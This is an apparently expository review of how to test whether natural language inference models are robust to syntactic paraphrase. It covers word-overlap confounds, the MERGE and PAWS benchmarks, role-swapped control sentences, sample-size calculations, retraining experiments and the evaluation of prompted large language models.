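Rewriting the premise and hypothesis in the same way restores their word overlap, but it also keeps their forms parallel, so a model that only matches the two sentences can still succeed. Only the particle shift always leaves word overlap unchanged.

Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs grouped by overlap. On entailed pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 99.7% at full overlap to 85.2% for overlap between 0.6 and 0.8, and to 55.5% below 0.2. On the other pairs, it rose from 13.3% to 86.2% to 96.7% across the same groups. Making only the hypothesis passive, as in the first row of the table, moves a pair from full overlap to the group between 0.6 and 0.8. That could lower accuracy on entailed pairs and raise it on the rest, even if the model handled the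 passive correctly.

These figures suggest only how large the effect of overlap could be, because the groups contain different pairs, and entailed pairs with few shared words probably require harder inferences. One such pair requires a model to know that a couple sitting in the grass are people who are outside.

Changing a sentence from active to passive also adds two words. Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long, so the extra length might make a model more likely to predict "neutral".

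Naturalness is harder to hold constant, because one of two equivalent constructions is usually more common, but researchers can at least measure it. Reinig and Markert (2023), in *Can current NLI systems handle German word order?*, used German, where the object can come first because the articles and verb endings show who does what. "Der Arzt warnt den Kunden" and "Den Kunden warnt der Arzt" both mean that the doctor warns the client, but the second order is less common. For each premise, they wrote one hypothesis that only reordered the words and one that swapped the roles, so that the client warns the doctor.

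They then scored naturalness by the log-probability that a language model assigns to each word given the rest of the sentence. Premises and role swaps both averaged about −30.5, and the reordered sentences averaged −36.5. Yet the best model, GBERT-large, was right on 87.9% of the reordered sentences and only 27.4% of the more natural role swaps. Unnaturalness therefore can't explain most of its errors.

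Word frequency matters most when the rewrite changes a content word. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes a "relative frequency bias", in which a language model predicts entailment if the event in the premise is rarer in the model's training text than the event in the hypothesis. These predictions are often correct because specific words, such as "sprint", tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, such as "run".

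Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, split a dataset of short statements by whether this rule gives the right answer. They measured AUC, which shows how well a model's confidence separates entailed pairs from the others. Llama-3-8B scored 74.0 where the rule works and 61.7 where it fails. After fine-tuning on other entailment data, it scored 85.2 and 62.5, so nearly all the improvement was on pairs where the rule works.

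A syntactic paraphrase keeps the verb, though not always its form. A synonym swap may replace a common verb with a rare one, and the rare verb alone may cause an error. A researcher who used such swaps as the comparison would underestimate how many errors the change in syntax causes.

### MERGE: new words in the same syntax

*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) tests models by changing words while keeping the syntax fixed. It takes a noun, verb or adjective that occurs in both sentences of a pair and replaces it with the same new word in each. In one SNLI pair, the premise that a yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain entails that a yellow dog is running outdoors. The entailment still holds when "teenage" replaces "yellow", although "teenage dog" is an odd phrase. The replacement changes the meaning of each sentence but preserves the relation between them, their syntax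 and their word overlap.

The new words come from masked language models, which predict a hidden word from its context. A replacement must be at least as probable in that context as the original word, belong to the same word class, appear nowhere else in the sentence, and suit both premise and hypothesis. Zgreabăn and colleagues kept only seed pairs with at least 20 variants, which left 2,222 pairs, less than a quarter of SNLI's test set. About half of these are entailment pairs, compared with a third of SNLI as a whole, probably because entailment pairs share more words.

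The variants seem valid. One of the researchers rated 100 of the SNLI variants and gave them all full marks for preserving the inference, although nine got less than full marks for fluency.

The control is incomplete, however, because the replacement words are rarer than the originals. They are about 0.5 points lower on the Zipf scale, a base-10 logarithm of word frequency, which makes them roughly a third as common. Each replacement appears in both sentences, so this should have little effect on which of the two contains the rarer words.

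The variants also keep some of the cues in SNLI that help a model guess the label without seeing the premise, as intended. A model given only the hypothesis scored 57% on the variants. Zgreabăn and colleagues compare this with 33% for random guessing, but always answering "entailment" would score about 49%, so the remaining cues help less than their comparison suggests.

In the first version of the paper, RoBERTa-base scored 90.1% on the seed pairs and 89.2% on the variants. By this measure, changing the words had almost no effect. But individual answers can change while the average stays stable, as happened on PaRTE. The later version adds that when a model classified a seed correctly, it also classified 97% of the variants correctly. For seeds classified wrongly, the paper gives a figure of about 80%. This must be the share of variants that models also got wrong, since otherwise they would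 be much more accurate on variants than on seeds.

These two figures give a rough baseline for the effect of lexical change. For a model with 90% accuracy on the seeds, about 2.7% of the variants go from right to wrong (3% of 90%) and about 2% go from wrong to right (20% of 10%). Swapping one shared word therefore changes whether the answer is correct in nearly 5% of cases, with syntax and overlap fixed. RoBERTa's flip rate on PaRTE was 8%. The 5% and 8% rates come from different data, so one can't be directly subtracted from the other, but they suggest that much of an 8% flip rate could occur without any change in syntax.

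### How much of the fall comes from the threshold

The main measure in MERGE is pattern accuracy, which the later version calls seed-variant accuracy. A seed pair counts as correct only if the model gets at least a set share of the pair's variants right. At a 90% threshold, RoBERTa-base fell by 4.5 points in the first version of the paper. Ordinary accuracy accounts for only 0.9 points of that drop. The other 3.6 come from the threshold, because a model that gets 17 of 20 variants right receives no credit for that pair.

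The 4.5-point fall reflects some real inconsistency, but not much. If RoBERTa-base had an independent 89.2% chance of answering each of 20 variants correctly, it would get at least 18 right for only about 63% of the seeds, a fall of 27 points. Most of its errors must therefore be concentrated on particular seed pairs, which it gets wrong in nearly every version.

In the later version, Zgreabăn and colleagues look for the threshold at which a model's pattern accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy on the seeds. They treat 100% as perfect generalisation, find that most models match at about 50%, and conclude that the models generalise poorly. But nearly any model would match well below 100%. If X is the number of correct answers among 20 variants, then

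(1/20) · Σ P(X ≥ k) = E[X] / 20, summing over k = 1 … 20.

The left side is the average of pattern accuracy over all twenty thresholds, and the right side is ordinary accuracy on the variants. Pattern accuracy never increases as the threshold rises, so it starts above its average and ends below it, unless the model gets all or none of the variants right for every seed. If a model is equally accurate on seeds and variants, its pattern accuracy will therefore match its seed accuracy somewhere between the lowest and highest thresholds, however small its inconsistency.

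Suppose a model gets every variant right for 89% of the seeds, every variant wrong for 10%, and half the variants right for the remaining 1%. Its ordinary accuracy is 89.5%. Its pattern accuracy is 90% for thresholds up to 50% and 89% above that, so it crosses 89.5% at a threshold of 50%. This model is almost perfectly consistent, yet it gets the same result as the models in the paper. The size of the drop in pattern accuracy at high thresholds is more informative than the point where it matches ordinary accuracy.

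A side experiment also suggests caution about high thresholds. When Zgreabăn and colleagues scrambled the letters of the replacement words, models did worst on the resulting nonsense at low thresholds but best at very high ones. Perhaps a model treats all the nonsense versions of a pair alike, so it gets either all or none of them right.

The first version also reported that most of the seed pairs that no model solved had wrong gold labels. The later version more cautiously describes 66% of the 30 seeds that every fine-tuned model got wrong as having high label variation, meaning that annotators disagreed about them. In one, the premise is that a man and a lady sign copies of books, and the hypothesis is that two people sign copies of their latest novel. Three of five annotators chose entailment, but nothing in the premise shows that the book is a novel or their latest. Sixteen of the 30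 pairs come from SNLI. These are only 0.7% of the seeds, too few to explain the fall of 4.5 points, but they are still a good reason to use seeds on which all the annotators agreed.

### Twins with the same words and a different meaning

A lexical control cannot detect a model that ignores word order. A particle shift only moves a word, so such a model has a flip rate of zero on these rewrites, which is the best possible score.

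The German results show that accuracy on paraphrases alone can be misleading. A BERT-base model correctly labelled practically all of the reordered sentences as entailed, compared with 87.9% for GBERT-large, but it did so by answering "entailment" almost every time. It was right on only 0.3% of the role swaps, compared with 27.4% for GBERT-large.

Each paraphrase needs a control sentence with exactly the same words but a different meaning. Swapping the subject and object produces one for many sentences, and moving a relative clause from one noun to another can also work.

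| Construction | Original hypothesis | Syntactic rewrite | Twin of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle shift | A woman is waking up a man. | A woman is waking a man up. | A man is waking a woman up. |
| Relative clause | The man holding the dog is watching the boy. | The man who is holding the dog is watching the boy. | The man is watching the boy who is holding the dog. |
| Possessive | The nurse's sister is photographing the doctor. | The sister of the nurse is photographing the doctor. | The sister of the doctor is photographing the nurse. |

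The best-known precedent comes from paraphrase identification, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) made new sentences by rearranging the words of real ones. The program labels each word as a noun, verb, place name and so on, and keeps the sequence of labels the same when it reorders the words. It picks the rearrangement to which a language model assigns the highest probability, and drops it if it is much less probable than the original. For example, it swapped the two names in "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched". Only about 3% of the source sentences produced a usable candidate.

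Annotators then corrected or rejected the sentences, and five people judged whether each pair were paraphrases. BERT, trained on ordinary question pairs from Quora, scored 90.5% on pairs of that kind and 33.5% on scrambled ones. Since 31.3% of the scrambled pairs were paraphrases, always answering "paraphrase" would have scored almost as well.

The human check was essential, because rearranging words does not always change the meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that 33% of the rearranged Quora questions and 12% of the rearranged Wikipedia sentences were still paraphrases of the original. In a human check of altered SNLI captions, Nie and colleagues found that 14% of the subject-object swaps were neutral instead of contradictory, and that 10% of the pairs were still entailed after an adjective was moved from one noun to another. It is therefore safer to score twins as "not entailed" than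 to insist on contradiction, and a person should check each one.

A twin also has to be plausible on its own. Many of Kim and colleagues' reversed passives were implausible, so they also swapped people's names in claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For example, "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" became "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". A hypothesis-only model got 16% of the swapped claims right, compared with 96% of the reversed passives. SNLI has few names, but many of its captions mention two people who could exchange roles. Kim and colleagues also excluded verbs such as "meet" and "kiss", because if a man meets a woman, she also meets him.

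Testing both edits that preserve meaning and edits that change it matters because a model can improve on one kind by getting worse on the other. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT on MultiNLI while randomly replacing words with synonyms. An automatic search for a synonym replacement that changes the model's answer then succeeded on 11% of pairs, down from 37%. But a search for an antonym replacement that leaves the answer unchanged succeeded on 63%, up from 57%. For RoBERTa, the antonym search's success rate rose from 56% to 67%. Not every antonym changes the correct label, so some of these unchanged answers were right, but this can't easily explain the increase. A test that used only synonyms would have shown a large improvement without showing that the models had become less sensitive to antonyms.

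### A design with four conditions

These controls fit into a small experiment in which every seed pair appears in four versions. The table shows one seed for particle shift.

| Condition | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A woman in a red coat is waking up a man. | A woman is waking up a man. | entailment |
| Syntactic | A woman in a red coat is waking up a man. | A woman is waking a man up. | entailment |
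| Lexical | A nurse in a red coat is waking up a man. | A nurse is waking up a man. | entailment |
| Twin | A woman in a red coat is waking up a man. | A man is waking a woman up. | not entailed |

All four hypotheses have seven words, all of which occur in the premise, so length and overlap are constant. Other constructions don't allow such a close match. A passive hypothesis, for instance, lowers the overlap. Its lexical counterpart should lower it by about as much, which can be done by replacing a word in the hypothesis, but not in the premise, with a synonym of similar frequency. It also makes sense to replace the same part of speech throughout, because in MERGE, replacing verbs seemed to cause more trouble than replacing nouns on MultiNLI, and less on SNLI, when the threshold was high.

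Three comparisons matter:

- **Original and syntactic.** The share of seeds whose label changes is the flip rate.
- **Syntactic and lexical.** If the flip rates are similar, the model is probably unstable under any small change. If the syntactic rate is clearly higher, the construction is a likelier cause.
- **Syntactic and twin.** The useful score is the share of seeds for which the model gets both right. A model that ignores word order scores zero.

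The flip rate determines the basic sample size. To estimate a rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

seed pairs. For a flip rate of 8% and a margin of two points, this is 3.84 × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.02² = 707, or about 700 pairs for each construction. With 233 pairs, the apparent size of Li and colleagues' MultiNLI test of passives, the margin would be 3.5 points. The formula assumes independent pairs, so the sample should include only one of the three hypotheses that SNLI has for each caption.

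Comparing the syntactic and lexical flip rates takes more data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the smallest difference that a test could detect before deciding whether to run it. For two rewrites of the same seeds, the smallest difference that a test would detect four times out of five is roughly

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(d / n),

where d is the share of seeds for which exactly one of the two rewrites changes the answer. If the flip rates are 8% and 5% and the flips are unrelated, d is about 12%. With 700 seeds, δ is then 3.7 points, so the test would miss the true difference of three points more than a third of the time. About 1,050 seeds would be enough. Smaller tests do more than miss effects. As *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out, the significant results that they do produce are more likely to exaggerate the true effect or reverse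 its direction.

Role-swapped twins need fewer pairs because models' scores on them differ so much. Most twins will come from entailed seeds, since swapping the roles in a false hypothesis usually leaves it false. If a third of 700 seeds are entailed, the 233 twins give a margin of error of at most 6.4 points, small enough to distinguish a model that scores near zero from one that scores 80%.

### Invalid rewrites

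The largest remaining threat is a rewrite that changes the correct answer. Let v be the share of such rewrites, r the probability that the model changes its answer when the correct label changes, and s its flip rate on valid rewrites. The observed flip rate is then

F = (1 − v)s + vr.

If 8% of the rewrites are invalid, a perfect model, with s = 0 and r = 1, will have a flip rate of 8%. Each of those flips is a correct answer that the test counts as a failure. With a more realistic r of 0.9, an observed rate of 8% implies a true rate, s, of about 0.9%. If 4% of the rewrites are invalid, the same observed rate implies a true rate of 4.6%.

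Li and colleagues' annotators rejected the labels of 8% of the label-preserving pairs, so an invalid rate of 8% is plausible. However, any labels that were already wrong before the rewrite would not cause flips.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* how much loose checking of rewrites can affect results outside NLI. They examined a program that replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. It had turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier switched from positive to negative, arguably correctly. When they tightened the requirements on meaning and grammar, the program's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Invalid rewrites don't account for the whole drop, because stricter rules also leave the program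 fewer replacements to try.

Morris and colleagues also advise against asking judges whether two sentences are "similar", since people may say yes when only a few words differ. They instead asked judges to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and the program's rewrites averaged only 3.28. The wording of the question matters even more for twins, which look very similar to the original but mean something else.

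With 700 seeds, people can check every rewrite. They should label each rewritten pair without seeing the original label or the model's answer. If they know which answers changed, they may look harder for faults in those rewrites and remove too many of them.

A model's accuracy on the twins also gives a rough estimate of r. Faulty rewrites that change who did what hardly affect the flip rate of a model that ignores word order, because it rarely changes its prediction in response. A model that handles twins well will change its prediction for most of these rewrites, and each correct change will raise its flip rate.

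## Retraining on rewrites to find the cause of a failure

If a model mislabels a pair after one sentence becomes passive, its training data may have contained too few passives, or the model may be unable to represent the construction or use it for inference. Better data would fix only the first problem. To find the cause, researchers train the model a little further on examples of the construction and test it again.

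### A small dose of the test

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) named this procedure in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who built the tree-attention network.) They start with a classifier that does well on an ordinary test set and badly on a challenge set. They train it further on a small number of challenge examples until accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the data, then measure accuracy on both test sets again.

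| Accuracy on the challenge set | Accuracy on the original test set | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| rises to near the original level | stays high | the original training data lacked variety |
| stays low | stays high | the model has a fundamental weakness |
| rises or stays low | falls | the two datasets conflict, for example in their label proportions or giveaway cues |

Liu and colleagues retrained ESIM and Decomposable Attention on examples from five existing "stress tests" for NLI. One test adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". ESIM needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap on both, and it kept its original accuracy. On a test with misspelled words, neither model improved much.

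Closing the gap is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about language, because it could have learned only to ignore "and true is true". Decomposable Attention also closed the gap without access to word order, so the test cannot require syntax.

ESIM also closed the gap on a test of numerical reasoning after training on 100 examples, which are surely too few to teach arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules score over 80% on that test. 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs are neutral. Both models became substantially less accurate on the original test set, which is consistent with their having learned cues specific to the new data.

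*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a similar trade-off for a RoBERTa-large model that judges statements against tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved the model's accuracy on altered test items but lowered its accuracy on the original ones.

### Networks that cannot see word order

The cause of Decomposable Attention's failure is certainly its architecture, because no training data can make it sensitive to word order. When Kim and colleagues retrained it on ordinary passives and passives with the roles reversed, it improved on the reversed ones only by getting worse on the ordinary ones. ESIM's accuracy rose on both, from 1.4% to 98.3% on the reversed passives and from 80.8% to 86.7% on the ordinary ones.

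The two tests that Kim and colleagues built from FEVER are better evidence than the reversed passives, because many of the reversed passives are absurd. One test swaps two people's names in a true claim. The other inserts random birth and death dates after a person's name in the premise, and the hypothesis gives a date for that person or someone else. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training on examples of each kind.

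| Model | Swapped names, before | Swapped names, after | Dates, before | Dates, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 4 | 14 | 29 | 47 |
| ESIM | 3 | 62 | 31 | 97 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 0 | 75 | 30 | 99 |

The name swaps made up less than 1% of the training data, so the two models that can use word order learned a lot from few examples. They must also have used the premise, because a hypothesis-only model fails on most of the swaps. But the test set had only 69 pairs, and the scores of ESIM and the transformer differ by nine pairs.

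All the swapped claims are also labelled contradiction, so the models might have started rejecting true claims about two people as well. Accuracy on the original FEVER pairs barely changed, but this is a poor check, because about 92% of the training pairs are neutral and the test pairs are probably similar. Accuracy on the same claims with the names in the right order would have been more informative.

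### What BERT learned from swapped subjects and objects

BERT has access to word order and learns a lot about grammar in pre-training, yet it accepted most of the false inferences in HANS. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested two explanations:

- **Representational inadequacy.** BERT's pre-trained representations lack some of the necessary syntactic information. It would then have to learn each construction separately, from many examples.
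- **Missed connection.** BERT has the information, but MultiNLI gives it little reason to use it for inference. A few examples of one construction should then help with others too.

"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" (Min et al., 2020) took hypotheses from MultiNLI, used each one as a new premise, and swapped its subject and object to make a new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". It labelled every pair neutral and added 101, 405 or 1,215 of them to the training data. It then trained 15 copies of BERT for each number of added pairs and compared them with 100 copies trained on MultiNLI alone.

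Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. With 405 added examples, accuracy on the HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects rose from 19% to 100%. Accuracy also rose on other constructions. On relative clauses where the words wrongly suggest entailment, it rose from 33% to 53%, 77% and 83% as the added set grew. The paper's introduction mentions the 83% alongside "about 400 examples", but reaching 83% took 1,215.

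Min and colleagues take this transfer as support for the missed-connection hypothesis. But a model can also improve on non-entailed pairs by predicting entailment less often, so the table includes the entailed HANS pairs for the same constructions. It shows accuracy in percent before and after training with 1,215 swaps, and the last column averages the two kinds of pair.

| Construction | Not entailed | Entailed | Average |
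|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 70.5 → 87.5 |
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 → 86 |
| Conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 64 → 73.5 |
| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 50.5 → 40 |

The gain on relative clauses averages 20 points rather than 50. The training made BERT worse on passives, where it now accepted 87% of the false inferences but only 67% of the true paraphrases.

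Several other constructions barely improved. When the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" and "The senator saw the actor", accuracy rose only from 7% to 13%. Accuracy on pairs like "The senators paid in the office danced" and "The senators paid in the office" rose from 0% to 2%. Average accuracy on the false inferences that test whether a premise entails its own clauses rose from 13% to 18%.

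Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's representations of the passive may be too weak for a small amount of training to help, which would support the inadequacy hypothesis for that construction. Another possible explanation is that BERT learned from the added training pairs that a change of order means no entailment. In every added pair, the hypothesis reversed the order of two noun phrases, and the label was neutral.

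That rule would explain much of the pattern. "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers" have the nouns in the same order, and BERT still accepted most such pairs. True passive paraphrases reverse the nouns, and BERT began to reject them. Pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise also keep the order, and they mostly stayed hard. In at least one clear exception, accuracy rose from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the order doesn't change. So the rule probably doesn't explain everything, but it makes the evidence for abstract syntactic knowledge weaker than the 83% suggests.

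Other training sets in the same study suggest a better mixture. Adding only true passive paraphrases did not help. Accuracy on the false overlap inferences was between 20% and 30%, compared with 28% for ordinary training. Because these rewrites never change the label, a model can learn to label them correctly without using word order. A set of 405 examples that mixed subject-object swaps with true and false passives worked better. BERT got 64% of the false overlap inferences and 92% of the true ones right, an average of 78%. With 405 swaps alone, it got 71% and 77%, an average of 74%.

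Training on passives did not help with HANS's false passives either, where accuracy was 1% even with 1,215 examples. But Min and colleagues always made the hypothesis passive, while in HANS the premise is passive. Researchers would need to test both directions to tell whether BERT had failed to learn the passive or had learned it in only one position.

### Short sentences and long ones

A model can also learn a construction only in sentences like those it was trained on. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested this with the dative alternation in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They turned 28 MultiNLI premises into templates, and crowd workers supplied phrases to fill the slots. One premise was "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land." An entailed hypothesis either used the other construction ("lend some of their land to Italy") or left out the recipient ("lend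 some of their land"). A contradictory hypothesis left out the thing lent ("lend Italy").

BERT, trained on MultiNLI, labelled 99.9% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 2.3% of the contradictions. After further training on up to 4,000 examples, it labelled about 90% of the contradictions correctly on templates it had not seen, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell by about two points. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, the original failure came from a gap in the training data that a little more training can fill.

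Rozen and colleagues then controlled how the training and test sentences differed. Simple templates had fewer than 16 words, with the verb at a depth of less than 4 in the parse tree. Complex templates had more than 25 words and a depth of more than 6. BERT did well on simple test sentences whichever kind it had trained on, but it did clearly worse on complex test sentences after training on simple sentences than after training on other complex sentences. Replacing the main verb with one BERT had not seen in training made little difference.

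Successful retraining may show only that the model can handle the construction in sentences of similar complexity. The experiment does not show whether length or depth caused the problem, because the two varied together.

The result for numbers contradicts the simple reading more directly. BERT learned to compare phrases such as "more than 7 years" and "less than 5 years", but only after about 10,000 examples. With a few hundred, it would have seemed to have a fundamental weakness. But when Rozen and colleagues trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They concluded that BERT had mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers, and that the weakness was in the model.

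The dative experiment is less informative about paraphrase than its topic suggests, because there was no failure on the paraphrase itself to explain. BERT already accepted practically all the entailed pairs before retraining, including those with the alternation. "Lend Italy" is also odd enough that a model might learn to reject it without using the premise. A stricter test would use twins in which the giver and the recipient swap roles, such as "The boy gave the girl a book" and "The girl gave a book to the boy."

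### Building the equivalence in

A designer can add a separate component to identify equivalent constructions, rather than rely on a classifier to learn them. The NeuralLog system of Chen and colleagues does this by combining logical rules with a paraphrase detector.

The detector handles changes of construction, in three steps:

1. A parser divides both sentences into phrases, such as "tall man" and "running down the road".
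2. The system pairs every phrase in one sentence with every phrase in the other.
3. An ALBERT model, a compact relative of BERT trained on a corpus of paraphrases, estimates the probability that each pair means the same. The system accepts those above 0.85.

In the worked example, "tall man" and "man who is tall" score 0.98, while "tall man" and "running along a road way" score 0.03. Once the system accepts a pair, it can replace one phrase with the other as it works from the premise to the hypothesis.

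The logical rules matter nearly as much as the detector. Removing them lowered accuracy on SICK by 15.6 points, to 74.7%. MED tests the inferences these rules cover, in which a phrase becomes more general or more specific. NeuralLog scored 93.4% on MED, and BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 44.7%. Training BERT on extra examples of these inferences raised its score to 71.6% but lowered its accuracy on "upward" inferences, one of the two main types, from 82.7% to 76.0%. On MED, building in the rules worked better than retraining and avoided this trade-off.

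However, the detector is itself a trained classifier, so the equivalence of constructions is not really built in. It could accept "the dog of the woman" as a paraphrase of "the woman of the dog" for the same reason that BERT accepted scrambled questions in PAWS. NeuralLog has a rule that treats "The turtle is following the fish" and "The fish is following the turtle" as a contradiction, which should catch some role reversals between whole sentences. But Chen and colleagues tested NeuralLog only on SICK and MED, and did not measure whether rewriting a sentence changes the system's answers.

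### Training for consistency

The retraining experiments above reward a model for correct labels. A more direct approach is to reward it for giving the same answer to every wording. There is an obvious danger, which *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* illustrates. Training for consistency alone led the model to give the same answer to every question. The remedy was a combined loss,

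L = ½ [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)] + λ · L_accuracy,

where p and q are the model's answer probabilities for the original and the paraphrase. KL is a measure of how far two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. A model that always answers "yes" has no consistency loss, so only the accuracy term, with weight λ, keeps it from doing so.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model for consistency across rewritten premises or hypotheses and then tested it on entailment. *RoParQ* works on multiple-choice question answering, training models to restate a question, paraphrase it, and check that the same option is still right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average spread in accuracy across three wordings of a general-knowledge question fell from about 22 to 16 points. The model also became more consistent on mathematics, but its accuracy there dropped from 73.8% to 68.5%.

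Llama's gain in consistency is probably overstated. The benchmark contains only questions that Llama, before retraining, answered reliably in some wordings but not others. Almost any change to the model would make it look more stable on such questions. Two models that were not used to select the questions improved less on general knowledge, from about 16 to 14 points for Mistral-7B and from 14 to 13 for Qwen3-4B. Mistral became slightly less consistent on mathematics.

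Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) did test on entailment in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, but they varied only the instructions around each premise-hypothesis pair. Their method needs no correct labels. It collects a model's answers to one pair under several prompt templates and trains the model to give the majority answer under all of them. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in percent. Agreement is the probability that two templates lead to the same label, and CB is CommitmentBank, a small NLI dataset.

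| Dataset | Agreement, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 52.8 → 67.6 | 32.3 → 39.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 52.8 → 68.7 | 31.0 → 35.8 |
| CB | 46.7 → 50.3 | 31.7 → 31.8 |
| RTE | 85.1 → 93.4 | 77.9 → 81.6 |

The gains extended to templates the model had not seen in training. But in the third round of ANLI, agreement rose by 16 points while F1 rose by less than 5, which means much of the new agreement must be on wrong answers.

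The same method could use syntactic rewrites instead of templates, but it would not correct the errors found with HANS. BERT almost always accepted passives, whether they kept the original roles or reversed them. A majority vote over these answers would be unanimous but often wrong, so training on it would reinforce the error.

Two other recent papers, neither about entailment, use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of showing it correct ones. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards equally informative answers to equivalent prompts, and *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards similar answers to paraphrased questions.

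*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) comes closest to testing syntactic transfer. Its problems list facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and ask a yes/no question about two of the people. The rewritten version changes some facts to the form "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles the list. The task resembles two-label entailment, but the rewrite replaces a content word as well as reversing the names.

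They trained Qwen3.5-9B on other relations and tested it on "in front of" and "behind". Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reached 100% on the training relations, but on the new ones the model was right on both versions or wrong on both in only 57% to 58% of cases, the same as before training. Adding a consistency loss made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for agreement raised that figure to 73.3%, and raised accuracy on the original wording from 55.6% to 81.2%.

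Jiang and Zhai caution that the two kinds of training used different data and computing budgets, so this is not a fair comparison. The reinforcement-learning result is also the better of two runs, and on lists of 256 or more people, the two versions agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. Still, the fine-tuned models repeat the pattern that Rozen and colleagues found with numbers, in which perfect scores on the trained cases did not carry over to new cases that follow the same rule.

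## Testing prompted large language models

A fine-tuned classifier takes two sentences and always returns the same label for them. A prompted language model also needs an instruction, may answer differently when asked twice, and replies in text that a program has to turn into a label. Its training data may also include the test examples. Any of these can cause the label to flip between paraphrases or hide a flip, so testing a prompted model requires more controls.

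### The instruction and the examples

Label names are part of the instruction. Mikami and Yanaka (2026), in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, prompted seven models to label each pair once with "yes", "no" and "unknown" and once with "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral", then averaged the results. Two wordings are a sensible minimum, but an average doesn't show how much the results differ between them.

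Label names also leave out rules that the annotators followed. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the classifiers of 24 papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer and needs no training. On INLI, an inference dataset with four labels, the September 2026 version of Jev scored 76.8%, against 92.4% for the original paper's method. Jev fell short on 34 of 46 test sets, and they attribute 18 of these shortfalls mainly to an annotation convention that the label name does not express. But adding sentences stating such conventions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average, so missing conventions may explain less of the gap than this count suggests.

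SNLI has a convention of this kind, since its workers knew that both sentences described the same photo. If a prompt omits this, the model has to guess whether two captions about boats concern the same boat, and a small change in wording could affect the guess. SNLI's labels also depend partly on believability, so the prompt should make clear whether "entailment" means logical certainty or what a reasonable person would conclude. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that six of 14 models scored above 95% at judging whether syllogisms were logically valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro and some others were near chance when the same answers were scored by whether the conclusion was believable.

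Examples in the prompt can help a great deal. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. With no examples, the models did poorly on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI. Adding one example clearly improved their results, but going beyond three or four added little.

But examples can also make answers less stable. When Mikami and Yanaka gave GPT-5.2 one example of each label, its accuracy stayed at 85%, but its agreement across versions of the same pair that used different content words fell from 92.7% to 87.1%. They drew new examples at random for each test item, so two versions of a pair usually came with different examples, which may have caused some of the disagreement. In a paraphrase test, the original and the rewrite should come with the same examples.

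They should also have the same reasoning setting. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found that turning on reasoning changed the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 1 of 100 moral scenarios, and those of Qwen3.5-397B on 9.

### Turning an answer into a label

Some answers contain no usable label. In Madur's experiment, 37 of 3,000 requests failed or returned text that the program could not read. *NEPSEE* (2026), a benchmark of sentiment in Nepali, reports missing or "don't know" answers for 0.6% of sentences with Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.3% with Qwen3.5-397B.

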